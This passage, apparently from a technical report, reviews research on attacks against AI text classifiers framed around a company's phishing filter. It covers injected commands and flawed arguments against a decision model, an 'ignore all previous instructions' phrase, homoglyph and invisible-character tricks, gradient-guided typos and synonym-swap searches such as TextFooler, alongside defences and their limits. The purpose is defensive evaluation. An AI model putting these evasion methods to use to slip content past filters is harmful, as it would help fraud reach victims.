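The two encoders' low accuracy makes these rates hard to interpret. A weak model may get many answers right by a narrow margin, so that almost any added text would flip them. This can't explain all the flips, because rewording flipped only 9 to 12% of the encoders' correct decisions. Their rates are also lower bounds, because nobody searched for attacks on these two models specifically. The second encoder had a lower ASR than Jev over all methods (34.0% against 46.3%), but it gave far fewer correct answers under attack because it had fewer correct answers to begin with. Nearly right options flipped 83.9% of its correct decisions. Our fraudster cannot edit the company's options, but the result illustrates how a design can resist one attack better and another much worse.

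Written reasoning may make a model more vulnerable to commands. StartLux 4B-Instant answers directly, while its sibling AutoThink can first reason in writing when it is unsure. On the variants that both could be tested on, commands succeeded 7.5 percentage points more often against AutoThink, while success rates for other kinds of attack differed by less than one point. AutoThink also had extra reinforcement learning, so the reasoning may not be the cause. If it is, giving up written reasoning removes some of the risk from commands but leaves most of it, since commands still flipped 64.9% of 4B-Instant's correct decisions.

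For the email company, the most important result is probably that flawed reasoning flipped 77.2% of Jev's correct decisions without giving any command. A keyword filter for commands matched only 17 of the 536 arguments, and the other arguments worked just as well. In one example, a customer asks how many virtual cards they can create per day, and Jev has to say what a complete answer must provide. It correctly chose the limit on cards. After someone appended an argument that the number depends on the customer's balance, Jev chose the balance, with a confidence of at least 0.96. A screen for injected instructions would miss this text because it contains none. A fraudster could similarly explain why a bank is writing from an unfamiliar domain, and honest companies sometimes send such explanations too.

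### What a confidence threshold catches

The company could let the filter act only on confident decisions and send the rest to a person. This is a sensible plan for ordinary texts. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) describes Jev's choice probabilities as well calibrated, meaning answers with a probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time. With two options, a probability of 90% for the chosen answer corresponds to a confidence of 0.8.

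*JevAdvBench* applied a threshold of 0.8 to questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently. Without an attack, 99.4% of the answers stayed above the threshold, and none of those were wrong. Under attack, only 58.7% stayed above it, and 23.5% of those were wrong, so 13.8% of attacked requests led to a wrong automatic decision. The attacks flipped 40 to 53% of decisions on these types of question, so the threshold seems to have caught most of the wrong answers, though the two sets of questions differ slightly.

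This protection required people to handle the other 41.3% of requests. A fraudster who can't get an email delivered might still exploit that requirement to overwhelm the reviewers. The protection also varied by attack: fewer than 1% of the answers above the threshold were wrong under synonym substitution and paraphrasing, but 81.6% were wrong under flawed reasoning and 98.1% under the strongest command. Raising the threshold to 0.99 still left 7.9% of the automatic decisions wrong and reduced the share of requests handled automatically to 37.7%.

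Other studies differ on how often attacks produce confident errors. In one of Li and colleagues' moderation tests, seven harmful requests got past Jev, all with low confidence, so a confidence threshold would have sent all seven to a reviewer. The search in *JevOut* (2026), which added natural-sounding context to the text, produced confident errors more often. It flipped 132 (45.5%) of the 290 decisions that Jev had made with a probability of at least 0.9. In 105 (36.2%) of the 290, the wrong answer reached a probability of at least 0.7.

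Li and colleagues used a fixed sentence in that test, while *JevOut* and *JevAdvBench* searched for text that worked on each question. Calibration is an average over ordinary texts, so it doesn't rule out texts on which the model is confidently wrong, and an adaptive attacker looks for those texts.

### Why injections sometimes fail

In some experiments, injected commands almost never changed Jev's decisions. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) adapted 510 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. In each case, a tool returns text that includes an attacker's request, and Jev chooses whether the agent will finish the user's task, call the same tool again or call the tool that the attacker wants. Jev chose the attacker's tool in nine cases (1.8%). Adding an order to ignore all previous instructions, which strengthens the attack on some LLM agents, reduced the successes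 to zero. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) found no flips in 10,240 tests with fixed injections, although its adaptive search did flip the same model.

Fixed attacks are weaker partly because they can't use the target's answers. In a sample of 465 question and method pairs from *JevAdvBench*, the first proposed edit flipped 13.1% of Jev's decisions and the full search flipped 43.2%. Some of this gain comes from having more attempts. Li and colleagues report that in the benchmark's first version, which used only fixed edits, an unverified opinion changed 12.1% of decisions. In the later version, opinions flipped 57.5% after a search, though on a somewhat different set of questions.

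Wu and Lim also tried an adaptive attack, which succeeded in only 3.5% of cases after 24 extra queries each. Their search was much more limited. It could vary the prefix (six options), the suffix (four) and the number of copies (three), but could not rewrite the attacker's request. The mean of the highest probability found for the attacker's tool still rose from 0.043 to 0.084, so the search was making progress, but rarely enough to change the decision.

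Fixed injections can also succeed. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) appended four simple templates to texts from 15 groups of sources. Each template flipped 15 to 32% of Jev's correct decisions, and 46.3% were flipped by at least one of the four. The tasks must therefore also help explain why these results differ from Wu and Lim's.

Wu and Lim's own data suggest what it is. For each case, they calculated how far Jev was from choosing the attacker's tool before the search began:

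margin = P(safe action) − P(attacker's action)

The search succeeded in one of the 468 cases where the margin was above 0.1 and the attacker's text was only part of a longer tool result. Where the attacker had written most of the result, the search succeeded in 4 of 29 cases with a margin above 0.1 and in all 13 cases with a smaller margin. Wu and Lim call this analysis exploratory, and most of the successes came from one attacker goal, sending out emergency services. But *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) offers a compatible explanation, that injections may fail when the rest of the input contradicts them.

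A phishing filter has less protection of this kind. The fraudster writes the whole email, and often no single feature shows that it is phishing. In Li and colleagues' moderation task, where the harmful request is stated in plain words, forged verdicts from an earlier check got nothing past Jev. On phishing, the same kind of forgery got up to 29% of the flagged emails through. A company that relies on the tool-choice results would therefore probably underestimate its risk.

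### A question that the model may not follow

A typed decision model's question exposes the model to reinterpretation, but it should also let the company state its own policy. Each option has a name, such as "phishing", and a definition, where the policy would go. Sun and colleagues tested whether models follow the definitions by swapping them, so that "yes" meant "no" and the reverse, and stating the new pairing in the input. A model that follows the definitions should then return the other name.

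On 1,200 questions with options named "yes" and "no", the exchange changed the meaning of 32.5% of Jev's decisions. It changed only 2.1% when the options were named 0 and 1, and re-sending unaltered requests changed at most 1.33%. For Laya, the exchange changed the meaning of 76.9% of decisions with "yes" and "no".

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) traces the effect in open models to how the software writes the options into the input. Laya's encoder receives each name followed by its definition, while Von's receives only the definition. The researchers changed these inputs but kept both models' weights the same. After they removed the names from Laya's input, changing the names no longer had any effect. When they added names to Von's input, its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 22.8% on tasks where the names contradicted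 the definitions. Ordinary language models that scored the same options also showed the effect, so it doesn't come from giving up written output. The study did not include Jev, whose code is closed.

The fraudster can't rename the company's options, so this isn't an attack under our threat model. But the company could write a careful definition of phishing and still get decisions based largely on what the model already associates with the word. A confidence threshold may not reveal this, because when names and definitions disagreed, the open models' confidence tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Azizi and colleagues suggest asking the same question twice with different option names and comparing the probabilities. If the probabilities differ and the policy is in the definitions, neutral names such as A and B can help. Neutral names raised the accuracy of one version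 of Laya from 74% to 89% on routing questions whose rule appeared only in the definitions.

A fixed-label detector has no question or definitions, so none of these experiments tests one. The closest design is the encoder that embeds question and text separately, because the vectors for its options stay the same as long as the question does. Scoring an email against a fixed vector is much like calculating w·h in the detector's classification layer. But the option vectors come from the wording of the question, whereas the detector learns w, and usually adjusts its encoder, from labelled emails. The word "legitimate" in a command would help the fraudster only if the detector had learned to associate it with legitimate mail. A false explanation could work the same way if it resembled the explanations in honest companies' emails. The company can't infer from the 44.0% and 57.5% measured on the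 separate encoder how often either attack would succeed against its own detector.

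## Testing the detector with altered characters

A fixed-label detector isn't given a question that it could reinterpret, and it doesn't follow commands, so the fraudster has to change the email itself. The easiest way is to misspell words. Spammers did this to get past filters long before language models existed, because a person can still read a word with one wrong letter, but a program may not recognise it.

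### How a typo changes what the model reads

The tokeniser is the program that cuts the email into tokens. *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025) gives the size of ModernBERT's vocabulary as 50,368 entries. The model has learned one starting vector for each entry. Common words usually have their own entry, but the tokeniser usually has to build misspelt words from smaller pieces.

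Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, show what happens to a film review that praises a film for saying "something rather beautiful about human nature". They replaced 5% of the characters with neighbouring keys, which changed four words:

| Original word | Tokens | Misspelt word | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| its | its | 8ts | 8, ts |
| and | and | abd | abd |
| rather | rather | rathee | rat, hee |
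| nature | nature | natuee | nat, ue, e |

BERT's tokeniser takes the longest vocabulary entry that begins the word, then the longest that continues from there, until it reaches the end. It splits "natuee" into "nat", "ue" and "e". The model then starts from the vectors for these pieces, which it learned from texts about other things. Later layers can use the surrounding words to repair some of the damage, but these combinations of pieces were rare in training. Splitting a word isn't harmful in itself. The tokeniser also splits the correctly spelt "communicates" into "communicate" and "s", which keep the meaning.

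On a set of long film reviews, BERT's F1 score fell from 0.93 without typos to 0.79 with 5% of characters changed and 0.62 with 10%. Kumar and colleagues blame the tokeniser. They tried two others, which did worse, but they did not retrain BERT to use them, so the comparison is weak evidence of which tokeniser is best.

These typos were placed at random, and in the example they missed "beautiful", which is probably the word that matters most for the verdict. *Adv-BERT* (2020) measured how much it matters which word contains the typo, using BERT on one-sentence film reviews. One typo in the least informative word lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 91.7%, and one in a random word lowered it to 86.1%. One in the most informative word lowered it to 69.0%, about as much as four random typos did.

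### Choosing the change with the model's weights

An attacker who has the detector's weights can calculate where to make the change. The method comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*. Let J be the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. For a phishing email J is −log p, so the fraudster wants to increase it. If a token a stands at some position in the text and the attacker considers replacing it with b, then

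change in J ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

Here e_a and e_b are the starting vectors of the two tokens, and g is the gradient of J at that position, which gives how much J changes when each number in the vector changes slightly. The paper writes the formula in an equivalent form, as a difference between two derivatives with respect to the token's identity.

In an invented example, the vectors have two components, e_b − e_a is (0.4, −0.4), and g is (1.5, −0.5). The estimated change in J is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the detector originally gave the email a phishing score of 0.90, J was 0.105. Adding 0.8 raises J to 0.905 and lowers the score to about 0.40, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 delivers the email.

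The formula is faster than running the model once for every possible swap. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give g at every position, and therefore an estimate for every swap. The estimate assumes J is linear, which is inaccurate for a large step between two tokens, so the attacker still has to run the model on the altered text to see whether it works. Ebrahimi and colleagues recalculated the gradient after every swap and kept the ten most promising versions at each step.

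The attack targeted a network that reads individual characters and sorts news articles into four topics. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the network's classification from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95% confidence). The attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters but needed to change only 4.18% on average. The changes hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

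The formula doesn't transfer directly to misspellings in BERT because it compares one token with another at the same position, and a typo can turn one token into three and shift every token after it. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Encodings* that this rules out gradient-based search over typos. An attacker can still use the gradient to find the most informative word, as *Adv-BERT* did, and then try its misspellings one by one.

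### Searching with verdicts alone

Most fraudsters won't have the weights, but they can find the important words by experiment. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced a method for this, DeepWordBug, in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. It replaces each word in turn with a token meaning "unknown" and records how far the score for the current verdict drops. Then it misspells the words that caused the largest drops, by swapping two letters or by replacing, deleting or inserting one. For networks that process text from left to right, it can also rank a word by how much the score changes when the network processes it. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

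One of DeepWordBug's eight test sets was a collection of spam and ordinary email from Enron. The attack made at most 30 character edits in emails averaging 190 words, and reduced the accuracy of a word-based network from 96.4% to 25.8%. Misspelling random words reduced it to 67.8%. The accuracy of a character-based network on the same emails fell less, from 95.6% to 75.4%.

The attack in *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) also queries the classifier after each candidate edit. It first submits each sentence on its own to find those that support the verdict, then deletes words from them one at a time to measure each word's effect. For each important word, it tries five changes: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a letter with a similar-looking or neighbouring one, and replacing the word with a related word. It keeps the change that lowers the score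 most and moves on to the next word. It stops when the verdict flips or when a separate model rates the text's similarity to the original at 0.8 or less.

TextBugger fooled the 2018 sentiment services of Amazon and Microsoft on every film review it tried, changing 1.2% of the words for Amazon and 5.7% for Microsoft. The reviews averaged 216 words, so length alone didn't protect them. People still labelled 94.9% of the altered texts correctly, compared with 95.5% of the originals. Some of the success came from substituting related words, so the rates don't measure altered characters alone. The important words TextBugger identified in film reviews were mostly obvious, such as "awful" and "terrible". A fraudster could probably guess the equivalent words in a phishing email without querying the classifier.

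Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found that misspellings hurt BERT, which uses word pieces, more than a network that knows only whole words, even though some of a misspelt word survives in its pieces. They tried every permitted edit to the inside of a word until one flipped the verdict. A single edit per sentence lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the word-based network's from 79.2% to 58.6%. The word-based network treats nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, whereas BERT splits each one differently, which gives the attacker many more inputs to choose from. DeepWordBug didn't search through alternative misspellings, which may be why word-based networks looked comparatively weak in its tests.

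### Characters that people can't see

The fraudster can also alter the text without any visible typo. Computers store each character as a number in the Unicode standard, and characters with different numbers can look identical on screen. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes four ways to make such hidden changes. An attacker can insert characters that take up no space, or replace a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet. An attacker can also use control characters to display letters in a different order from the stored one, or to hide letters that the stored text still contains.

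At the time, Google Translate rendered "paypal" into Russian correctly, but when the researchers replaced one Latin "a" with its Cyrillic look-alike, it produced the Russian word for "papa". Fraudsters were using look-alike characters as early as July 2000, when one registered a copy of PayPal's domain with a capital "I" in place of the final "l". That swap was meant to deceive customers, but a look-alike in the body of an email may be meant to deceive only the filter.

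Boucher and colleagues searched for the best positions for the altered characters with a genetic algorithm, which keeps 32 candidate versions and recombines the best for up to ten rounds. On IBM's detector of toxic comments, up to five changes lowered performance by as much as 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on that detector or on two BERT-type models, probably because the tokenisers discard those characters. A company should therefore test each kind of character separately on its own detector.

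The researchers also attacked RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The attack produced the target label in up to 80.0% of attempts when the search had access to the model's probabilities, and in up to 79.6% when it had access only to the chosen label. One-third of these attempts targeted the label the model already gave, so the success rate on the others was about 70%. Hiding the model's probabilities from outsiders would have made little difference to this attack.

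The table collects the main results. All these models are old, and the attackers could usually make as many queries as the search required.

| Study | Target | Edit limit | Accuracy before | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Character network, news topics | 10% of characters | 91.7% | 98.2% of attacks succeed |
| Gao and colleagues | Word network, spam | 30 edits | 96.4% | 25.8% accuracy |
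| Li, Ji and colleagues | Google Perspective, toxic comments | Similarity above 0.8 | 98.7% | 60.1% of attacks succeed |
| Pruthi and colleagues | BERT, film reviews | 2 edits | 90.3% | 24.6% accuracy |
| Jones and colleagues | BERT, six tasks | 1 edit in every word | 86.2% | 6.6% accuracy |

For newer encoders, *Modeling the Attack* (2025) tested a ModernBERT detector of AI-written text. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI-written text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, was about 0.998 for simple character edits and 0.967 for look-alikes. But when the researchers mixed several kinds of character edit and set the threshold for 1% false alarms, the detector caught only 59.3% of the AI-written texts. A mail filter has to work at a low false-alarm rate, so the company should look at that kind of figure and not at the AUROC. The detector had also been fine-tuned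 on original texts and altered versions of them, and the results don't show how it would do against a search that adapts to its answers. Researchers have also used altered characters to get injected instructions past deployed injection detectors.

### Cleaning the text before the detector reads it

The company should start with Unicode normalisation, which replaces variant forms of a character with a standard one. The common form, NFKC, converts full-width and decorative letters to plain ones but leaves a Cyrillic "a" unchanged because it is a different letter. Catching it also requires a table of look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium publishes one, but Boucher and colleagues call a complete mapping a daunting task because Unicode is so large. A table of single characters also misses pairs such as "rn", which resembles "m".

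Such a table would ruin ordinary Russian or Greek text if the filter applied it to every email, because it would turn some of the letters into Latin ones. Converting letters only in words that mix alphabets avoids most of this damage. The filter should also check links before it normalises anything. If it turns a look-alike of a bank's domain into the real domain, it destroys some of the best evidence that the email is phishing.

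The next step is to remove invisible characters and resolve the control characters, so that the detector receives the letters in the order in which the recipient sees them. This takes little computation and blocks three of Boucher and colleagues' four attacks, provided the list of characters is complete. It does not stop visible typos. Deleting every invisible character damages legitimate text, since Persian spelling uses one of them and some emoji depend on another. Hebrew and Arabic emails may contain direction controls for good reason, so the software should resolve them rather than treat them as proof of fraud.

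Another way to do both steps is to render the email as an image and read it back with character-recognition software. In Boucher and colleagues' test on a translation system, this stopped all the invisible-character, reordering and deletion attacks and most of the look-alike-character attacks. It also lowered translation quality on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread that text.

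### Correcting the spelling

An ordinary spelling checker stops some attacks that use visible typos, but not enough of them. When Li, Ji and colleagues ran TextBugger's altered film reviews through Microsoft's checker, the attack's success rate against Amazon's service fell from 100% to 20.8%. For toxic comments sent to Google's Perspective, it fell only from 60.1% to 35.6%. Where TextBugger had replaced a whole word with another, the checker corrected fewer than 10% of the replacements, since they were correctly spelt. TextBugger hadn't searched for misspellings that the checker would miss, so an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

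Pruthi and colleagues trained a word recogniser to process text before it reaches the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change the representation. It then uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word. When it can't identify a word, it can pass the word on unchanged, use a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or substitute the neutral word "a".

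The neutral word worked best. It raised BERT's accuracy under one edit from 45.8% to 75.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by two percentage points. The second recogniser misidentified fewer words (6.9% against 10.6%) but gave slightly less protection, with BERT's accuracy at 73.0%. Each distinct output that a misspelling can produce gives an attacker another option, and the neutral word replaces many of these outputs with one.

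Substituting a neutral word also discards information. On a task of judging whether two sentences have the same meaning, it lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0% because it replaced some correctly spelt names. Names matter in phishing because the sender often pretends to be a particular bank. A recogniser trained on English would also turn much of a French email into neutral words, so a company with multilingual mail would need to detect the language first and have a recogniser for each language.

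### Encodings that come with a guarantee

Spelling correction can fail badly when typos are more frequent. Jones and colleagues allowed one edit inside every word, leaving the first and last letters in place. Under this rule, even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions. A limited search through such versions reduced the average accuracy of BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser to 35.3% across six tasks.

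Their alternative, robust encodings, groups words that a typo could confuse and gives the classifier only the group's most frequent word, without trying to find the intended one. For example, a typo can turn both "at" and "aunt" into "aut". If "at" and "aunt" share a group, the typo doesn't change the classifier's input, but the classifier can no longer tell the two words apart. If they don't, the software assigns "aut" to the more frequent word, "at", so a typo in "aunt" can still change the input. Larger groups make the encoding more stable but remove more of the meaning.

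Because each sentence has few possible encodings, a program can usually check them all. The researchers could therefore calculate that BERT classified 71.3% of test texts correctly under every permitted combination of typos. This is a stronger result than withstanding one particular search for typos that fool the classifier. It doesn't cover edits outside the permitted set, such as two edits in one word, a changed first letter or an inserted space.

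The encoding lowers accuracy on ordinary text from 86.2% to 76.1%. Given BERT's 6.6% accuracy under attack, the encoding gives more correct decisions overall only if at least 13.5% of all texts carry such an attack. The share in most companies' mail is probably far lower, although a missed phishing email may do more harm than a held newsletter. The encoding also relies on the 100,000 most frequent English words. It replaces words outside that list with a blank, or with an English word if they look like a typo of one, which would affect foreign languages and unusual names.

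### Training on noisy text

The company can also leave the text unchanged and add misspelt copies to the detector's training data. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, distinguishes this general training from methods that use a particular model's loss to choose the most harmful misspellings. Training on random typos helps little against typos chosen to fool the model. It raised accuracy under attack from 6.6% to 12.2% in Jones and colleagues' test, but lowered it from 45.8% to 41.0% in Pruthi and colleagues'. Adversarial training, which adds typos that fooled the model, reached 47.0%. The models had learned to handle the misspellings they saw in training but not misspellings of new words.

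Noisy training is still useful for legitimate emails, because colleagues and customers make typos too. It also leaves their names and language unchanged. The company should add typos to legitimate emails as well as to phishing. Otherwise the detector may learn to treat bad spelling as evidence of fraud and hold emails from people writing in a second language.

### Whether an LLM judge avoids the problem

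LLM judges also use tokenisers, so they share the weakness to some degree. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), the extra letter in "asssembly" can produce the token "sembly", which a model has rarely seen. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that language models whose tokenisers keep whole words tend to be more vulnerable to single-character noise than those that use smaller pieces. In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), putting the prompt in capital letters reduced accuracy three times as much for a conventional language model as for one that builds its words from bytes. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that randomly varying how the tokeniser splits words during training makes language models more robust.

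However, a strong judge can often repair the text. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular LLMs read many look-alike characters as the originals. Finding characters that the models missed required a search, which turned up some that people can read easily, including a version of the digit 7 that Gemini didn't recognise. Encoding a whole message, another attack on judges, is of little use to the fraudster because the recipient couldn't read it.

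None of these studies shows how much safer a current judge is than a detector when both receive the same misspelt phishing emails. The judge probably has an advantage, because a large model was trained on many more misspellings than a small encoder. But text can be normalised and stripped of invisible characters before it reaches either system. If the company tests both on uncleaned text, part of the judge's measured advantage may come from handling alterations that a short program could have repaired for the detector.

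## Testing the detector with substituted words

Spelling correction can repair many misspellings before the detector reads an email, but it won't catch a fraudster's swap of one correctly spelt word for another. If many phishing emails in the detector's training data contained "suspended" and few contained "on hold", a message that says "on hold" may get a lower score although it makes the same threat. Researchers have tested this kind of attack mostly on film and restaurant reviews, and they disagree about whether the altered reviews keep their meaning. The swaps have to preserve something different in a phishing email than in a review, so the company can't simply adopt either side's figures.

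### How TextFooler chooses words

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that later ones are usually compared with. The attacker needs the classifier's probabilities but not its weights, so a fraudster who learns only whether a message arrived would have to run TextFooler on a copy of the detector.

Like TextBugger, TextFooler deletes words one at a time to find those that matter most for the verdict:

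importance of a word = P(label | text) − P(label | text without the word)

If removing a word changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score, which moves the word up the ranking. It skips stop words such as "the" and "when" because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

TextFooler then takes the most important word and looks for replacements in a table of word vectors, which other researchers had adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. It collects up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. It drops neighbours that are a different part of speech and substitutes each of the rest into the sentence. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors, then rules out any version that differs too much from the original.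 TextFooler sends the remaining versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, it returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the original label's probability and moves on to the next word.

A hypothetical classifier labels the review "The plot is dull and the acting is wooden" negative with a probability of 0.94. Removing "dull" lowers this to 0.71 and removing "wooden" lowers it to 0.82, while removing "plot" or "acting" barely changes it. TextFooler therefore starts with "dull", whose importance is 0.23.

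| Replacement for "dull" | Result |
|---|---|
| dullness | Dropped, because it is a noun |
| blunt | Dropped, because the sentence changes too much |
| boring | P(negative) = 0.95 |
| dreary | P(negative) = 0.85 |
| drab | P(negative) = 0.78, so TextFooler keeps it |

For "wooden", suppose "stiff" gives 0.46 and "stilted" gives 0.41. Both change the label, and TextFooler picks "stiff" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original. The classifier now labels "The plot is drab and the acting is stiff" a positive review. The attack took 15 queries: one for the original, nine for the sentence with each word removed in turn, and five for the replacements. In a real case, a classifier changed its label for a negative film review after "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances" and "totally" became "fully".

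Much of TextFooler's effect comes from how it ranks words for replacement. It reduced BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

### Letting a language model propose the words

Choosing a substitute from a table of word vectors ignores the rest of the sentence. In "The restaurant service was poor", this method might replace "poor" with "broke". Two attacks published in 2020 use BERT to generate replacements instead. BERT was trained to predict hidden words from the words around them, so it can generate replacements that fit the context.

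*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides an important word and lets BERT fill the gap. The word BERT chooses can fit the gap but reverse the meaning. For example, BERT may well replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good". BAE therefore filters the proposals by part of speech and sentence similarity, as TextFooler does. It can also insert a new word beside an important one.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to suggest replacements for a word without masking the original. Leaving "cat" unmasked makes BERT less likely to turn "I like the cat" into "I like the dog". A single pass through BERT also produces candidates for every word in the text. For sentiment tasks, the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, because BERT doesn't distinguish them from synonyms. The researchers concede that some candidates are still antonyms or irrelevant words.

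They compared their attack with TextFooler on the same fine-tuned BERT classifiers. The query columns give the average number of queries per text.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | Queries | After BERT-Attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 1,134 | 11.4% | 454 |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 95.6% | 6.6% | 743 | 5.1% | 273 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 357 | 10.6% | 213 |
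| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 4,403 | 15.5% | 1,558 |

BERT-Attack also changed fewer words than TextFooler, an average of 4.4% of a film review compared with 6.1%. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's own tests on Yelp reviews, BAE reduced BERT's accuracy from 95% to 31% by replacing words and to 12% by replacing and inserting them. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 27%.

As in the misspelling studies, these tests used old classifiers and allowed unlimited queries. The fake-news test is the closest to phishing, because its classifier detects something an author may want to hide. But its figures combine attacks on real news with attacks on fake news. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier call real news fake and much harder to make it call fake news real. A fraudster has to do the equivalent of the harder task, which is to get phishing classified as legitimate. If the company averaged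 the results of attacks on its phishing and legitimate emails, it could badly overestimate how much phishing would get through.

### Whether the altered texts still mean the same

The people who designed these attacks also had human readers check the altered texts, and the results looked good. In Jin and colleagues' check of 100 altered film reviews, readers gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time and rated the pairs as highly similar.

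Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected to asking about similarity because two long passages can look similar even if the one word that differs reverses the meaning. They instead asked readers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts scored 3.28 on average, below 4 ("agree"). In one, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

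Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter by raising the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and by adding a grammar checker. Readers now agreed on average that the changed texts kept their meaning, but the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets. The word-similarity minimum had the largest effect on the success rate, which rose to 53–87% without it.

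Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found another reason for the high success rates. TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so a series of small changes can take the text far from the original. When they compared every version with the original instead, at the same sentence-similarity threshold, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. Like Morris and colleagues, they also give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.5, which is looser than the 0.7 in Jin and colleagues' description.

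Their best-known result is that 96 to 99% of successful attacks did not preserve meaning. Nobody read those attacks in full, however. The researchers took 100 word swaps from each of four attacks, showed each swap in a window of 11 words, and asked five crowd workers whether it preserved the meaning. They accepted a swap if the average answer was at least "somewhat agree", and calculated the share of valid attacks from the share of accepted swaps:

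P(valid attack) = Σ p(i) × qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and q is the share of swaps that readers accept. For TextFooler, q was about 0.24, so an attack has about a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 6% if it changes two, and 1% if it changes three.

The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that it therefore overestimates the share of valid attacks, partly because a reader who sees several changes is less likely to accept the whole text. But some texts are probably easier to reword than others, so acceptable swaps may cluster in the same texts, which would make the true share higher than the formula's estimate.

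Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked at where the poor swaps come from. They began with PWWS, an attack that takes its replacements from the WordNet dictionary. Of the 26,600 words it swapped, only 20% were replaced with a synonym for the right sense of the word, and 75% with a synonym for a different sense, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it".

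The other sources of replacements did worse. TextFooler's vectors produced an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense per 30 candidates for a word. BERT produced 0.14 with the word visible and 0.08 with it hidden. Chiang and Lee mix up which of these methods belongs to BERT-Attack and which to BAE, but this doesn't affect the counts. Most of the other candidates had no dictionary relation to the original word. Some may have been acceptable in context, but Chiang and Lee didn't ask readers about them.

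The filters can't make up for this. The sentence encoder gave nearly the same similarity score whether Chiang and Lee replaced words with synonyms or with antonyms. A word's vector also tends to lie closer to its inflected forms than to its true synonyms, so the stricter TextFooler often just changes word endings. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" changed BERT's classification. The grammar checker, which is meant to catch ungrammatical substitutions, reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text when Chiang and Lee put in an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms.

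The attacks look less hopeless in a larger reader study. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people reviews of up to 50 words that nine attacks had altered, and asked whether each review was positive or negative. Their results are in the last column of the table, next to those of Hauser and colleagues.

| Attack | Success rate on Yelp reviews | Single swaps that keep the meaning | Attacks in which every swap does (estimate) | Readers still give the correct label |
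|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90% | 24% | About 4% | 86% |
| PWWS | 92% | 13% | Slightly less | 75% |
| BERT-Attack | 93% | 7% | Below 2% | 71% |
| BAE | 32% | 3% | About 1% | 55% |

Readers labelled 86% of TextFooler's altered reviews correctly, almost as many as the 89% for unaltered reviews. For BAE's altered reviews the figure was 55%, which is close to guessing. The two studies used different texts and classifiers, but that hardly explains the gap between 4% and 86% for TextFooler. The main reason is probably that a substitution can change a review's meaning without changing its label. If "pizza" becomes "pasta" in a complaint about a restaurant, the statement is different but the review is still negative.

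### What a phishing email has to preserve

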